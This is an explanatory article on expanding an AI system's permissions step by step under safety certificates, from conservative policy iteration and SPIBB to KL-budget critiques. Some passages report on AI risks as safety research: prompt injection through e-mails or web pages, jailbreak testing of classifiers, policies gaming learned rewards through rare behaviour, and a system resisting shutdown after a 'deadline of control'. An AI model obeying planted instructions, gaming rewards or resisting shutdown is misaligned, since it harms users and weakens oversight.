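# Starting from a safe but useless AI system and expanding what it may do step by step

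## What the strategy is and what it assumes

Stepwise expansion is a strategy for building and deploying AI systems. Developers start with a system they trust because it does very little, then expand what it may do one step at a time, taking each step only after the system passes a safety test. Versions of the strategy appear in reinforcement learning (training software by rewarding good results), in statistics and in how AI companies release their models. These versions differ a good deal in what counts as passing the test.

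Suppose a shop installs an AI assistant to handle refund requests sent by e-mail. On the first day, the assistant passes every request to a clerk. Because it neither pays nor refuses refunds, it cannot pay a fraudster or turn away an honest customer, but it also saves nobody any work.

The shop then considers letting the assistant pay claims under $20 when the carrier's record shows that the parcel never arrived. For a month, the assistant only records what it would have decided while the clerks make the real decisions, and the shop counts the payments that would have been wrong. If there are few enough, the shop switches payments on, and the expanded assistant becomes the baseline for the next proposal. Otherwise, the assistant keeps forwarding claims. The next proposal might concern broken items or claims up to $50, and the shop would again test the addition before either approving it or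 returning to the baseline.

### The argument by induction

The reasoning behind the loop has the form of a mathematical induction. S₀ is the assistant that forwards everything, and Sₙ is the assistant after n approved additions. S₀ is safe. If Sₙ is safe and the evidence for the next addition is sound, then Sₙ₊₁ is safe. So the assistant is safe after any number of additions.

The induction needs a safe starting system and a valid certificate for each step. A certificate is the evidence or proof on which the shop approves the addition, together with the assumptions behind it. The strategy also needs the steps to lead to a useful system. The induction doesn't ensure this, because an assistant that forwards requests forever still satisfies the argument.

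A safe starting point is easy to find for one class of rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of run-time controls for AI agents (systems that act through software tools), covers rules whose every violation shows up at a definite point in the record of actions. Blocking an action can never add such a violation, so blocking is a safe default. This result applies only to harm done by acting. If the law requires the shop to settle claims within fourteen days and the clerks fall behind, an assistant that forwards everything to them contributes to the breach through inaction. The assistant's safety also depends on the clerks, who now make every decision.

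Certificates are harder. In *Secure Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) studied a small model of a learning system in which a teacher can grant a student program a permit for one tool call or one export of data. The permit expires after a set time, the teacher can revoke it, and any update of the system's preferences cancels it. Their complete proof shows that six security rules hold after every step from the starting state, and a program then checked 6,262 reachable states and more than 72 million transitions without finding a violation. The same search found 21,708 cases in which the system allowed a tool call or an export although nothing had confirmed the source of the instruction. A web page could plant an instruction, the student program would propose the action under its valid permit, and none of the six rules would prevent it. For the shop, the equivalent is a customer's e-mail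 with a hidden order to pay.

The induction was correct, but the rules it preserved, which Drechsler and Plump had written down, were incomplete. They fix this by requiring a confirmed source for tool calls and exports too, which makes the system depend more on the outside components that report where an instruction came from. If one of those components makes an error, the check that depends on it lets the action through. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a method for updating policies in reinforcement learning, has a similar limit. It keeps every update inside a certified region of parameter settings, but the guarantee covers only a specified set of safety-critical situations.

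A sound certificate can also stop being valid. The shop ran its test on customers who had never heard of the $20 rule, and once they learn about it, some will send in claims for $19. Additions can also interact. Permission to change a delivery address may be harmless, and so may permission to send a free replacement, but together they let a stranger redirect goods. The test therefore has to cover the whole assistant, including the addition.

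Small risks also add up across approvals. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which is about agents that replace repeated reasoning with stored results, warns that accepting a small risk separately for each of many candidates eventually lets a bad one through. The same applies here. If each approval has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake, the chance that twenty in a row are all sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An operator who wants the final system to be safe has to account for error over the whole chain of approvals.

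### Permission and capability

"Expansion" can mean two things. The shop can let its existing assistant do more, or it can replace the underlying model with a more capable one. The two are easy to confuse because a single product launch may include both.

Some organisations deliberately separate what an AI system can do from what it may do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil grades each system on two five-level scales, one for capability and one for permission. Capability sets the upper limit on permission, and a risk assessment determines how far below that limit the system should work. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and carry out an entire repair from a stated goal, but a person approves the consequential actions because a badly launched repair can corrupt other data downstream.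 Another system helps engineers with oil-field equipment and only gives advice, since nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the part is down the well. The company can restrict the data system to giving advice, or raise its permission again later, without reassessing its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the underlying point that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, so developers can choose how much autonomy it has.

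When an operator withdraws a model's permission to do something, the ability that training produced remains in the model. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and hand them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, was the same model with some of those safeguards lifted. The public version therefore had the same hacking ability, but the classifiers restricted access to it. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get past the safeguards in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats them across the board), though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

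The difference between granting permissions and training the model matters for the induction. If a permission turns out badly, the operator can return to the baseline, although this doesn't recover money already paid to fraudsters. Training that turns out badly creates a risk as soon as the model exists, before any customer has used it. Staged deployment, which releases a finished model to progressively wider groups, controls only permissions.

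Permission to use a new tool or call on other agents can increase what the whole system is able to do, which blurs the line between permission and capability. Each component of ExxonMobil's data system is at the third capability level, but the assembled system, in which a supervising agent directs the others, reaches the fourth. Zheng and colleagues therefore assess the assembled system.

### The basic terms

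*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) concisely states the problem that most of the technical work shares. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The forwarding assistant's policy is to forward every request with probability 1. A language model is also a policy, since it assigns probabilities to possible responses to a text.

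A reward measures how well an action serves the goal, here perhaps the minutes of clerks' time saved. A loss measures how far the action breaks a constraint, here 1 for a wrong payment and 0 for anything else. The risk tolerance, written α, is the highest rate of harm that the operator declares acceptable, say one wrong payment per hundred requests. The task is then to find the policy π with the highest average reward among those whose average loss is at most α:

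maximize E[reward under π], subject to E[loss under π] ≤ α.

Nobody can observe the true average loss, so the shop must estimate it from a sample. A statistical procedure can turn the sample into an upper bound on that loss. A 95% confidence level means that, over many repeated uses, the procedure would give a correct bound at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that a particular addition has a 95% chance of being safe.

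The remaining terms concern the distance between the baseline policy, which the shop trusts, and a candidate policy, which someone has optimized for usefulness but not yet shown to be safe. Suppose the assistant now pays a random 10% of claims for broken items under $20 and forwards the rest, while under the candidate policy it would pay 40%.

| Action | Probability under baseline | Probability under candidate | Likelihood ratio |
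|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Forward | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The likelihood ratio is the candidate's probability for an action divided by the baseline's. The shop can use it with the baseline's records to estimate the candidate's losses. If one request in 200 has ended in a wrong payment under the baseline, each of those payments counts four times, so the estimate for the candidate is four in 200, or 2%. The shop learns that this is over the tolerance of 1% without letting the candidate pay anyone. The calculation assumes that future requests resemble past ones.

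It also fails for the assistant as it was on the first day, which never paid a claim. The ratio for paying has zero in its denominator, and the records contain no payments to reweight. Evidence for the first step away from a completely inactive baseline has to come from somewhere else, such as the clerks' decisions.

KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of the ratios, with each action weighted by how often the candidate takes it. Here that gives 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 0.67, or about 0.31. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Prinster and colleagues note that a cap on the likelihood ratio also caps the KL divergence. The reverse does not hold, because the average can be small even when one rare action has become a thousand times more likely. Conservative policy iteration, an early reinforcement-learning method, is based on the related idea that a small departure from a trusted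 policy can do only limited damage.

### Where the idea comes from

The strategy's earliest precursor was meant to reduce programming work and was unrelated to safety. Turing (1950) estimated that sixty people might need fifty years to program a machine that could pass for a human in conversation, and suggested building a "child machine" and educating it instead, partly through reward and punishment. Turing added that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside the pupil. The same is still true of anyone who certifies a language model by testing its behavior.

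In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang based a safety argument on the idea of a child machine. They argued that artificial general intelligence would have to start with little knowledge and few resources. At first it could neither charm its keepers nor hide its abilities, so people could teach it under supervision and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang thought mathematical guarantees were impossible for a system that learns in an unpredictable world. They relied instead on the claim that a system cannot go from harmless to existentially threatening in a single step, which leaves people time to intervene.

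Language models don't fit this picture well. Bieger and colleagues treated learning to read and gaining access to the internet as dangerous steps that a supervisor could delay. But a language model takes in an enormous amount of text before it does anything else. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that it acquires most of its skills at that stage, and that human values are added afterwards. They propose training that is closer to an upbringing, with text that progresses from simple to complex and conveys values from the start. Their proposal is a sketch without experiments, and *Formal Raising* (2026) adds explicit rules that a program can check. Until someone makes such an upbringing work, a language model's harmless start has to come from restricting what it may do.

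Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed a procedure for this upbringing. In "experience-based AI", a system grows from a small seed of code through many changes. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) wanted these changes to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The system phases in a change if it proves useful in experience and drops it otherwise. Meanwhile, teachers test what the system has understood. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, they use the results to decide whether to proceed, teach the material again or return to the design stage.

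Steunebrink preferred this approach to proofs, which depend on idealized assumptions about the world. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) also objected that a system might prove that every change serves its original goal when the goal itself is flawed. But Steunebrink accepted that, with this approach, the teaching must be complete before a "deadline of control", after which the system could use force or persuasion to prevent people from switching it off. A record of past changes that went well does not show how near that deadline is.

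A more recent proposal is to deliberately keep a system's capabilities below a ceiling. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at Convergence Analysis in early 2025, describes a "Goldilocks Zone" of capabilities that are enough to deliver much of the benefit people hope for from superintelligence but too little to cause a catastrophe. A system in the zone would be strong in its own field and weak elsewhere. For instance, a drug-discovery assistant would have knowledge of chemistry but no skill at persuasion or at copying itself to other computers. Where developers cannot be sure that a system is below the ceiling, they must also be able to notice trouble and intervene in time.

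The chain has to lead somewhere useful, and if the zone exists, expansion can get there without reaching the most dangerous abilities. Mateusz leaves open whether it exists, and concedes that in many fields, including medical research, the beneficial abilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones. The hopeful evidence was that language models at the time had very uneven skills, and that AlphaFold, a specialized AI system for biology, was already delivering important benefits without itself posing an existential threat. Later general models have weakened the case. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell. The company had not explicitly trained them for this task, and the same skill is useful for both gene therapy and designing dangerous viruses.

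## Improving on a trusted policy without doing worse

Every expansion replaces a policy that people trust with one they know less well. Reinforcement-learning researchers have spent more than twenty years on one version of this problem, which is how to change a policy so that it scores no worse than the baseline, or worse by only a small known amount.

The problem is hard because each decision affects the situations that follow. Suppose the shop's assistant now handles whole conversations, and a candidate policy offers replacements where the baseline offered refunds. Customers will write back about replacements that arrive late or broken, and the baseline's records contain few such messages. An estimate based on those records can therefore be wrong about the whole conversation even if it is right about the first reply.

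### Mixing in a small share of the new policy

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) starts with the risk of changing a whole policy at once. Suppose a system estimates how good each situation is, with every estimate accurate to within e, and switches everywhere to the action that looks best. Its score can then fall by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, meaning that a reward one step later counts for γ times as much as a reward now. At γ = 0.95 the multiplier on e is 38, so an error of 0.01 could lower the score by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

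Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, keeps the old policy π and mixes in a small share α of a candidate π′:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

With α = 0.01, the system follows the candidate in a random one per cent of its decisions and the old policy in the rest. Let A be the candidate's average advantage, meaning how much better its choices score than the old policy's in the situations that the old policy visits, if the old policy takes over again afterwards. Let ε be the largest size of this advantage, positive or negative, in any single situation. Kakade and Langford proved that

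gain in score ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

The first part is the gain predicted from the old policy's data, and the second is a penalty for ending up in unfamiliar situations. Until the system first follows the candidate, it encounters exactly the situations in which A was measured. The chance that it has not yet followed the candidate after t decisions is (1 − α)ᵗ. Once it has, the proof assumes the worst case. The penalty therefore arises only when the system follows the candidate now and has also followed it earlier, so for small α the penalty is roughly proportional to α², while the gain is proportional to α. Halving α halves the gain and cuts the penalty to about a quarter. If A is positive, a small enough α gives a net improvement. *Safe Policy Iteration* gives the general form of this argument, which is that similar policies lead to similar situations, so value estimates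 made under one remain useful for the other.

The proof supports only tiny steps. If R is the largest possible reward, choosing α = (1 − γ)A/4R guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R. With R = 1, γ = 0.95 and an advantage of 0.1, the system may follow the candidate in one decision out of 800, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The algorithm then measures the advantage of a new candidate and repeats. At an accuracy of 0.1, it stops after at most 7,200 rounds.

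The method also requires more freedom to experiment than a cautious operator would grant. Kakade and Langford assume that the learner can restart from situations drawn from a chosen distribution, and their estimation procedure tries actions uniformly at random in the situations it samples. This is harmless in a simulator, but in the shop it would mean paying and refusing real claims at random. The guaranteed improvement is also an average over those restart situations, so performance from the system's ordinary starting point may not rise at every update.

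Large systems cannot store a separate value for each situation, so they have to approximate the values, usually with a neural network. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration and its extension, safe policy iteration, still lacked versions that keep the guarantee at each step when values are approximated.

### Trust regions and KL penalties

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) extended the idea from mixtures to policies in general. The new policy can take any form as long as it stays in the trust region, meaning within a set distance of the old policy. The theory limits the KL divergence between the two policies in every situation, but the practical algorithm limits only the average, which worked about as well in experiments. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derived a worst-case bound on how much a step under the average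 limit can lower the score.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) replaces the constraint with a change to the training objective. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version that clips the likelihood ratio between the new and old policies to a narrow range around 1. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2 and the old policy takes a good action with probability 0.10, raising that probability above 0.12 in one update does not improve the objective further.

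Developers of language models commonly add a KL penalty as well. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, give the usual objective:

maximize E[reward] − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy).

The reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses. The reference policy is usually the model before this stage of training, and β sets how large the penalty is for departing from it. Developers add the penalty because maximizing the learned reward alone has made responses worse.

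A trust region moves with the policy, so a hundred small steps, each inside its own trust region, can lead far from the original baseline. This penalty is measured from the baseline itself, so it penalizes distance from the baseline throughout training, although a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

Neither technique gives language models a usable version of the 2002 guarantee. A model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token changes the context for all the later ones. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the classical bound to a response of 4,096 tokens with a divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. Under that bound, the gain predicted during training could be wrong by up to 1,677, even though the largest possible reward is 1. The paper's tighter bounds reduce this to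 4.1 in its most favorable worked example, which is still larger than any possible improvement.

This divergence is partly unintended, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for what should be the same policy. Li and colleagues propose leaving a whole response out of training if any of its tokens exceeds the limit, since one bad token makes the rest unreliable as evidence.

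*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rederives the bound using response length instead of the discount factor, because language-model training usually doesn't discount, which makes the original bound infinite. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits on early tokens, which affect the rest of the response. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) is still motivated by the 2015 bound. In current practice, then, trust regions mainly keep training stable, and using one does not certify that the new policy is no worse than the old one.

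### Copying the baseline where the records are thin

All these methods alternate between acting and updating, so someone has to let each intermediate policy run. Other methods learn from a fixed set of records the baseline has already produced, and nobody runs the new policy until training is complete.

One method is high-confidence policy improvement, which Prinster and colleagues trace to work by Thomas and colleagues in 2015. The operator splits the baseline's records in two, trains candidate policies on one part, and uses the other to calculate a lower bound on each candidate's score, reweighting the baseline's results by likelihood ratios. A candidate replaces the baseline only if its bound is high enough. The method works poorly on long sequences because the ratios multiply. If a candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to take each of twenty recorded actions, that record gets a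 weight of about a million. The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid the reweighting. Their method, SPIBB, needs the records and the baseline policy that produced them. It counts how often each pair of a situation and an action occurs, and puts pairs with fewer than N occurrences into a "bootstrapped set". For these pairs the new policy copies the baseline's probability exactly. SPIBB then estimates a model of the environment from the records and uses it to assign the remaining probability. In each situation, this probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among the actions that occur at least N times there. SPIBB re-estimates the values under the changed policy and repeats until nothing changes.

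Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such update with four actions, of which the first and the fourth are rare in the records:

| Action | Estimated value | Enough records? | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but the estimate rests on too few cases, so its probability stays at 0.2. SPIBB also keeps action 1 at its baseline probability, even though it looks worst. The variant lets the new policy take a rare action less often than the baseline does, but never more often, so the new policy drops action 1. The variant was even safer than the original in most of the tests, but it has no proof of safe improvement, and it can remove a good action that looks bad because of a few unlucky records.

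Like reweighting, SPIBB cannot improve on the shop's first-day assistant, because every payment has a count of zero and the new policy therefore copies the baseline's probability of zero. SPIBB can only improve a policy that already sometimes does what it should do more often.

### How many visits the proof needs

The threshold N can come from theory. Building on an earlier theorem, Laroche and colleagues give a count that is sufficient if every pair reaches it:

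N ≥ 8V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2 × S × K × 2^S/δ).

V is the largest possible value of a policy, ζ is the loss of score the operator will accept, S is the number of situations, K is the number of actions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If each pair of situation and action is visited that many times, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that is best in the estimated model is within ζ of the true optimum, and so at most ζ worse than the baseline.

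A small grid of 25 squares with four possible moves on each has 100 pairs of square and move. With a maximum value of 1, an accepted loss of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a failure probability of 0.05, the first factor is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 320,000, and the logarithm is about 25.6. Their product is about 8.2 million visits for each pair, or at least 820 million recorded moves in total. Halving the accepted loss would quadruple that total.

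SPIBB's own guarantee, Theorem 2 of the paper, removes the requirement that every pair reach the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √((2/N) × ln(2 × S × K × 2^S/δ)) − (estimated gain over the baseline).

The square-root term covers errors in the estimated model, and it shrinks as N grows. But a larger N also puts more pairs into the bootstrapped set, which leaves less to optimize and lowers the estimated gain. The constant in this theorem is twice as large, so the error term alone does not fall to 0.1 until about 33 million visits per pair. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the proof loses a factor of two at one step, but they have not proved the tighter version.

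No realistic set of records comes close to such counts, so Laroche and colleagues tune N to be large enough for safety and small enough to permit some improvement. Their experiments use values such as 5, 10, 20 and 100. At N = 20, the error term for the grid is about 128, but no policy can lose more than 1, so the theorem is true but rules nothing out. The evidence for SPIBB's safety therefore comes from its performance in tests. They could compare values of N because they knew the true environment and could score every trained policy in it. An operator with only a fixed set of records has to choose N without that check.

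The allowance ζ also covers only one round, so accepted losses add up over successive approvals, as do the risks of a mistaken approval. If ζ is 0.1, losses over ten rounds could span the whole scale from 1 to 0 without violating the guarantee for any single round.

### How SPIBB performed

In the main test, the learner must cross a 25-square grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time and otherwise backwards or to one side. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times, each time generating new records from the baseline, training a policy with every method and scoring it in the true environment. They report the average score over all runs and over the worst 1%. The second figure matters more here because a method that usually helps can still occasionally produce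 a disastrous policy.

Ordinary learning from the records, with no safeguard, beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with large amounts of data. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large set of records contains them only once or twice, and the learner bases its plan on those few lucky outcomes.

One rival safe method plans for the worst environment consistent with the data. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and did not head for the goal. Another, RaMDP, subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions. It did very well on average with the penalty setting at 0.003, but at 0.004 its policies stayed away from the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning. Even at the best setting, it had some catastrophic runs on small data sets. High-confidence policy improvement was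 nearly safe, though its best setting corresponded to a confidence level of only 10%. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the baseline except with a low N and ten recorded journeys, and the variant did even better.

SPIBB's advantage depends on how good the baseline is. In randomly generated environments with a nearly optimal baseline, only the two SPIBB methods still performed acceptably in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning and RaMDP scored higher on average and were safer than SPIBB, which was too cautious when data were scarce.

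For problems with too many situations to count, Laroche and colleagues combined SPIBB with DQN, a standard method that estimates the value of actions with a neural network. The task was to steer a simulated helicopter whose position and speed vary continuously, so no situation occurs twice. They replaced the visit count with a pseudo-count that adds up how close the recorded situations are to the present one. Over 300 runs, plain DQN did worse than the baseline on average. The combined method did better than the baseline on average when N was at least 1, and also in the worst tenth of runs when N was at least 8.

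The pseudo-count works because a helicopter needs similar steering at nearby positions. There is no such obvious measure of distance between customer e-mails, since changing one word can turn a valid claim into an invalid one.

### Softer limits and unknown baselines

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. With N at 20, an action with 19 records is frozen and one with 20 is entirely free. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget. Each change of probability is multiplied by the uncertainty about that action, and the total in any situation has to stay within a limit:

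Σ (uncertainty of action) × |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ budget.

The uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so four times as many records let the policy shift twice as much probability at the same risk. In tests on random environments, the faster of their two algorithms beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs. They report that the method keeps a safety guarantee, but the guarantee needs additional assumptions, and its bound worsens with the cube of the planning horizon, while SPIBB's worsens in proportion to the horizon. They claim no guarantee for the neural-network version.

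Both methods need to know the baseline's probabilities, which is a problem when the baseline is a group of people. The shop could use its clerks as the baseline instead of the idle first-day assistant, but it has only a record of what the clerks did. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline from the share of cases in which each action was taken. Their theorem adds an error term that depends on the number of complete sequences in the records, and no choice of settings can reduce it. For the 25-square grid, reducing this term to 0.1 with a failure allowance of 0.05 would take about 25 million complete journeys.

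In practice the loss was much smaller. Simão and colleagues trained policies for the helicopter on 1,000 data sets and counted how many of the policies beat the true baseline's average score. They estimated the baselines by training a neural network to imitate the recorded actions.

| Method | 3,000 recorded moves | 10,000 recorded moves |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without a safeguard | 0.1% | 7.6% |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | 87.6% |
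| SPIBB, known baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft version, known baseline | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft version, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 99.6% |

Not knowing the baseline hardly matters with 10,000 moves, but with 3,000 it removes a good part of the protection. Simão and colleagues name measuring uncertainty in large problems as the main obstacle for this family of methods, and leave repeated rounds of improvement to later work.

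### A high-confidence test for language models

Chittepu and colleagues applied the other approach, a test on data held back from training, to small language models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). They train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a separate cost model that scores harmfulness. They then train the language model to maximize the helpfulness score while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average harmfulness score below a limit. The model then answers prompts not used in this training, and a statistical test computes an upper bound on its average harmfulness score. If the bound exceeds the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the operator can keep the earlier model.

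This test avoids the exploding likelihood ratios. The candidate can write real answers to the test prompts without sending them to anyone, so nobody has to infer its behavior from the baseline's records. If a system's actions change the world, its operator can test it this way only in a simulator.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest model, allowing a failure rate of 10%. It never returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty successes in a row are just enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 10%. But every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment didn't show whether the procedure would reject a bad one. In a separate comparison, with one run at each of five limits, their procedure met all five, while a similar method without the final test broke the two strictest.

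The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge may fail when people rephrase requests to evade detection. It also applies to the average score from a learned cost model, which may wrongly rate a harmful response as harmless. Because the score is averaged, many very mild responses can offset a few dangerous ones.

### No worse on the measured reward

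In most of this literature, "safe" means that the new policy's average score, measured by the reward somebody wrote down, is no lower than the baseline's, or not much lower. On the grid, the learner gets a reward of 1 for reaching the corner and 0 for everything else, so a route that damages something on the way scores as well as one that doesn't. If the shop rewards its assistant for minutes of clerks' time saved, a policy that pays every claim immediately will beat the baseline. With enough records, SPIBB would certify that policy as a safe improvement, and more data would only make the result more certain.

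The shop can subtract a penalty for each wrong payment, but it has to identify those payments from its records, where an undiscovered fraud appears as a success. Even a correctly recorded harm can be outweighed. If the penalty for a wrong payment equals the value of ten saved minutes, the policy can make any number of wrong payments, as long as each one comes with more than ten minutes saved elsewhere. A separate limit on harm, like the one Chittepu and colleagues impose, prevents this exchange for the harms their cost model detects.

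## Setting how far a new policy may depart from the old one

Because KL divergence is an average, a KL limit can allow a very large change in rare situations. Suppose one e-mail in 10,000 contains a certain phrase, and the baseline answers such an e-mail with a large refund one time in a million. A candidate policy almost always pays that refund when the phrase appears and otherwise behaves exactly like the baseline. On e-mails with the phrase, the KL divergence is about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Averaged over all e-mails, it is 13.8/10,000, or about 0.0014 nats. The shop's earlier candidate, which paid 40% of claims for broken items instead of 10%, had a divergence of 0.31 nats, more than 200 times as much.

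This matters mainly because training searches for whatever raises the reward. Random changes to a policy would rarely produce the one phrase that a fraudster can use. Skeptics of KL budgets suspect that any reasonable budget around a trusted policy will include some unsafe policy, since a policy can be unsafe because of a small part of its behavior. If that unsafe policy also earns a high reward, a strong optimizer is likely to find it.

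Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, calculated how cheap rare changes can be. If the baseline gives a response with probability q, and a new policy gives it a small share s of the time, with s much larger than q, the cost in KL divergence is about

s × ln(s/q).

Suppose the reward model overrates a response by t points, and the policy gives that response c/t of the time. This adds c points to the average score for any t. As t grows, the response becomes rarer and the policy's KL divergence from the baseline shrinks towards zero, provided that the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that badly overrated responses are not too improbable under the baseline. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the baseline.

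Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found light ones. The highest-scoring response their search found for the larger model was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would move the new policy 13.35 nats from the old one and raise the average score by less than 0.03. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, a KL penalty leads to good outcomes, though they think real errors are probably not independent. A reward with a fixed maximum also rules out unlimited gains from rare responses, but the maximum doesn't protect the shop from the phrase in the e-mail, where the harm is an ordinary refund.

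### When the baseline is itself a prediction

For a language model, the reference policy is usually a model that has learned to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a policy can stay close to such a model while behaving very differently from the people it predicts. Suppose the shop's clerks never give out a customer's address, but a model of the clerks can't rule this out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that matches the model, giving out the address once in a thousand times, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the clerks, because their probability of giving it out is zero.

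The main theorem is about an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any event that has never occurred in the data, each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until the event and predicts reward-seeking behavior afterward. The variant's program is longer by the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the switch. If this took only 20 bits, the variant would start with about a millionth of the original's weight. Data from before the event cannot change that ratio, because both hypotheses made the same predictions. The predictor would therefore give reward-seeking behavior after the event a probability of at least about one in a million, and an optimizer that switched to it would add only about 13.9 nats to its total KL divergence from the predictor.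 A real description would take more bits, but the added divergence would still not depend on how long the behavior lasts.

More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous data sets. Switching to another measure of distance does not always help. Total variation, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

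Cohen and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary language model has this weakness. An agent played a teacher in a chat, and Mixtral, an open language model, served as both the student and the reference policy. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier. In early attempts, a standard KL penalty had failed, either because the reward outweighed it or because the agent learned nothing, so they designed the agent so that it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

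With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. After a few silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts more silence, so the agent uses much of its budget at the start and very little after that. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence.

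Making the conversations longer under the same total budget lowered the divergence per token, but empty replies remained about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. A developer who tracks the per-token figure would therefore see it fall while the behavior stayed about the same or got worse. The experiment supports the claim that a predictor tends not to assign very low probability to simple behavior, and that training can exploit this. It did not test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple, and the behavior it produced, a rude teacher, was far from catastrophic.

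Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference policy. It keeps a set of still plausible hypotheses about how the trusted people act, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is in the set, no action gets a higher probability than the people give it, so a KL limit measured from this reference is at least as strict as one measured from the people. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

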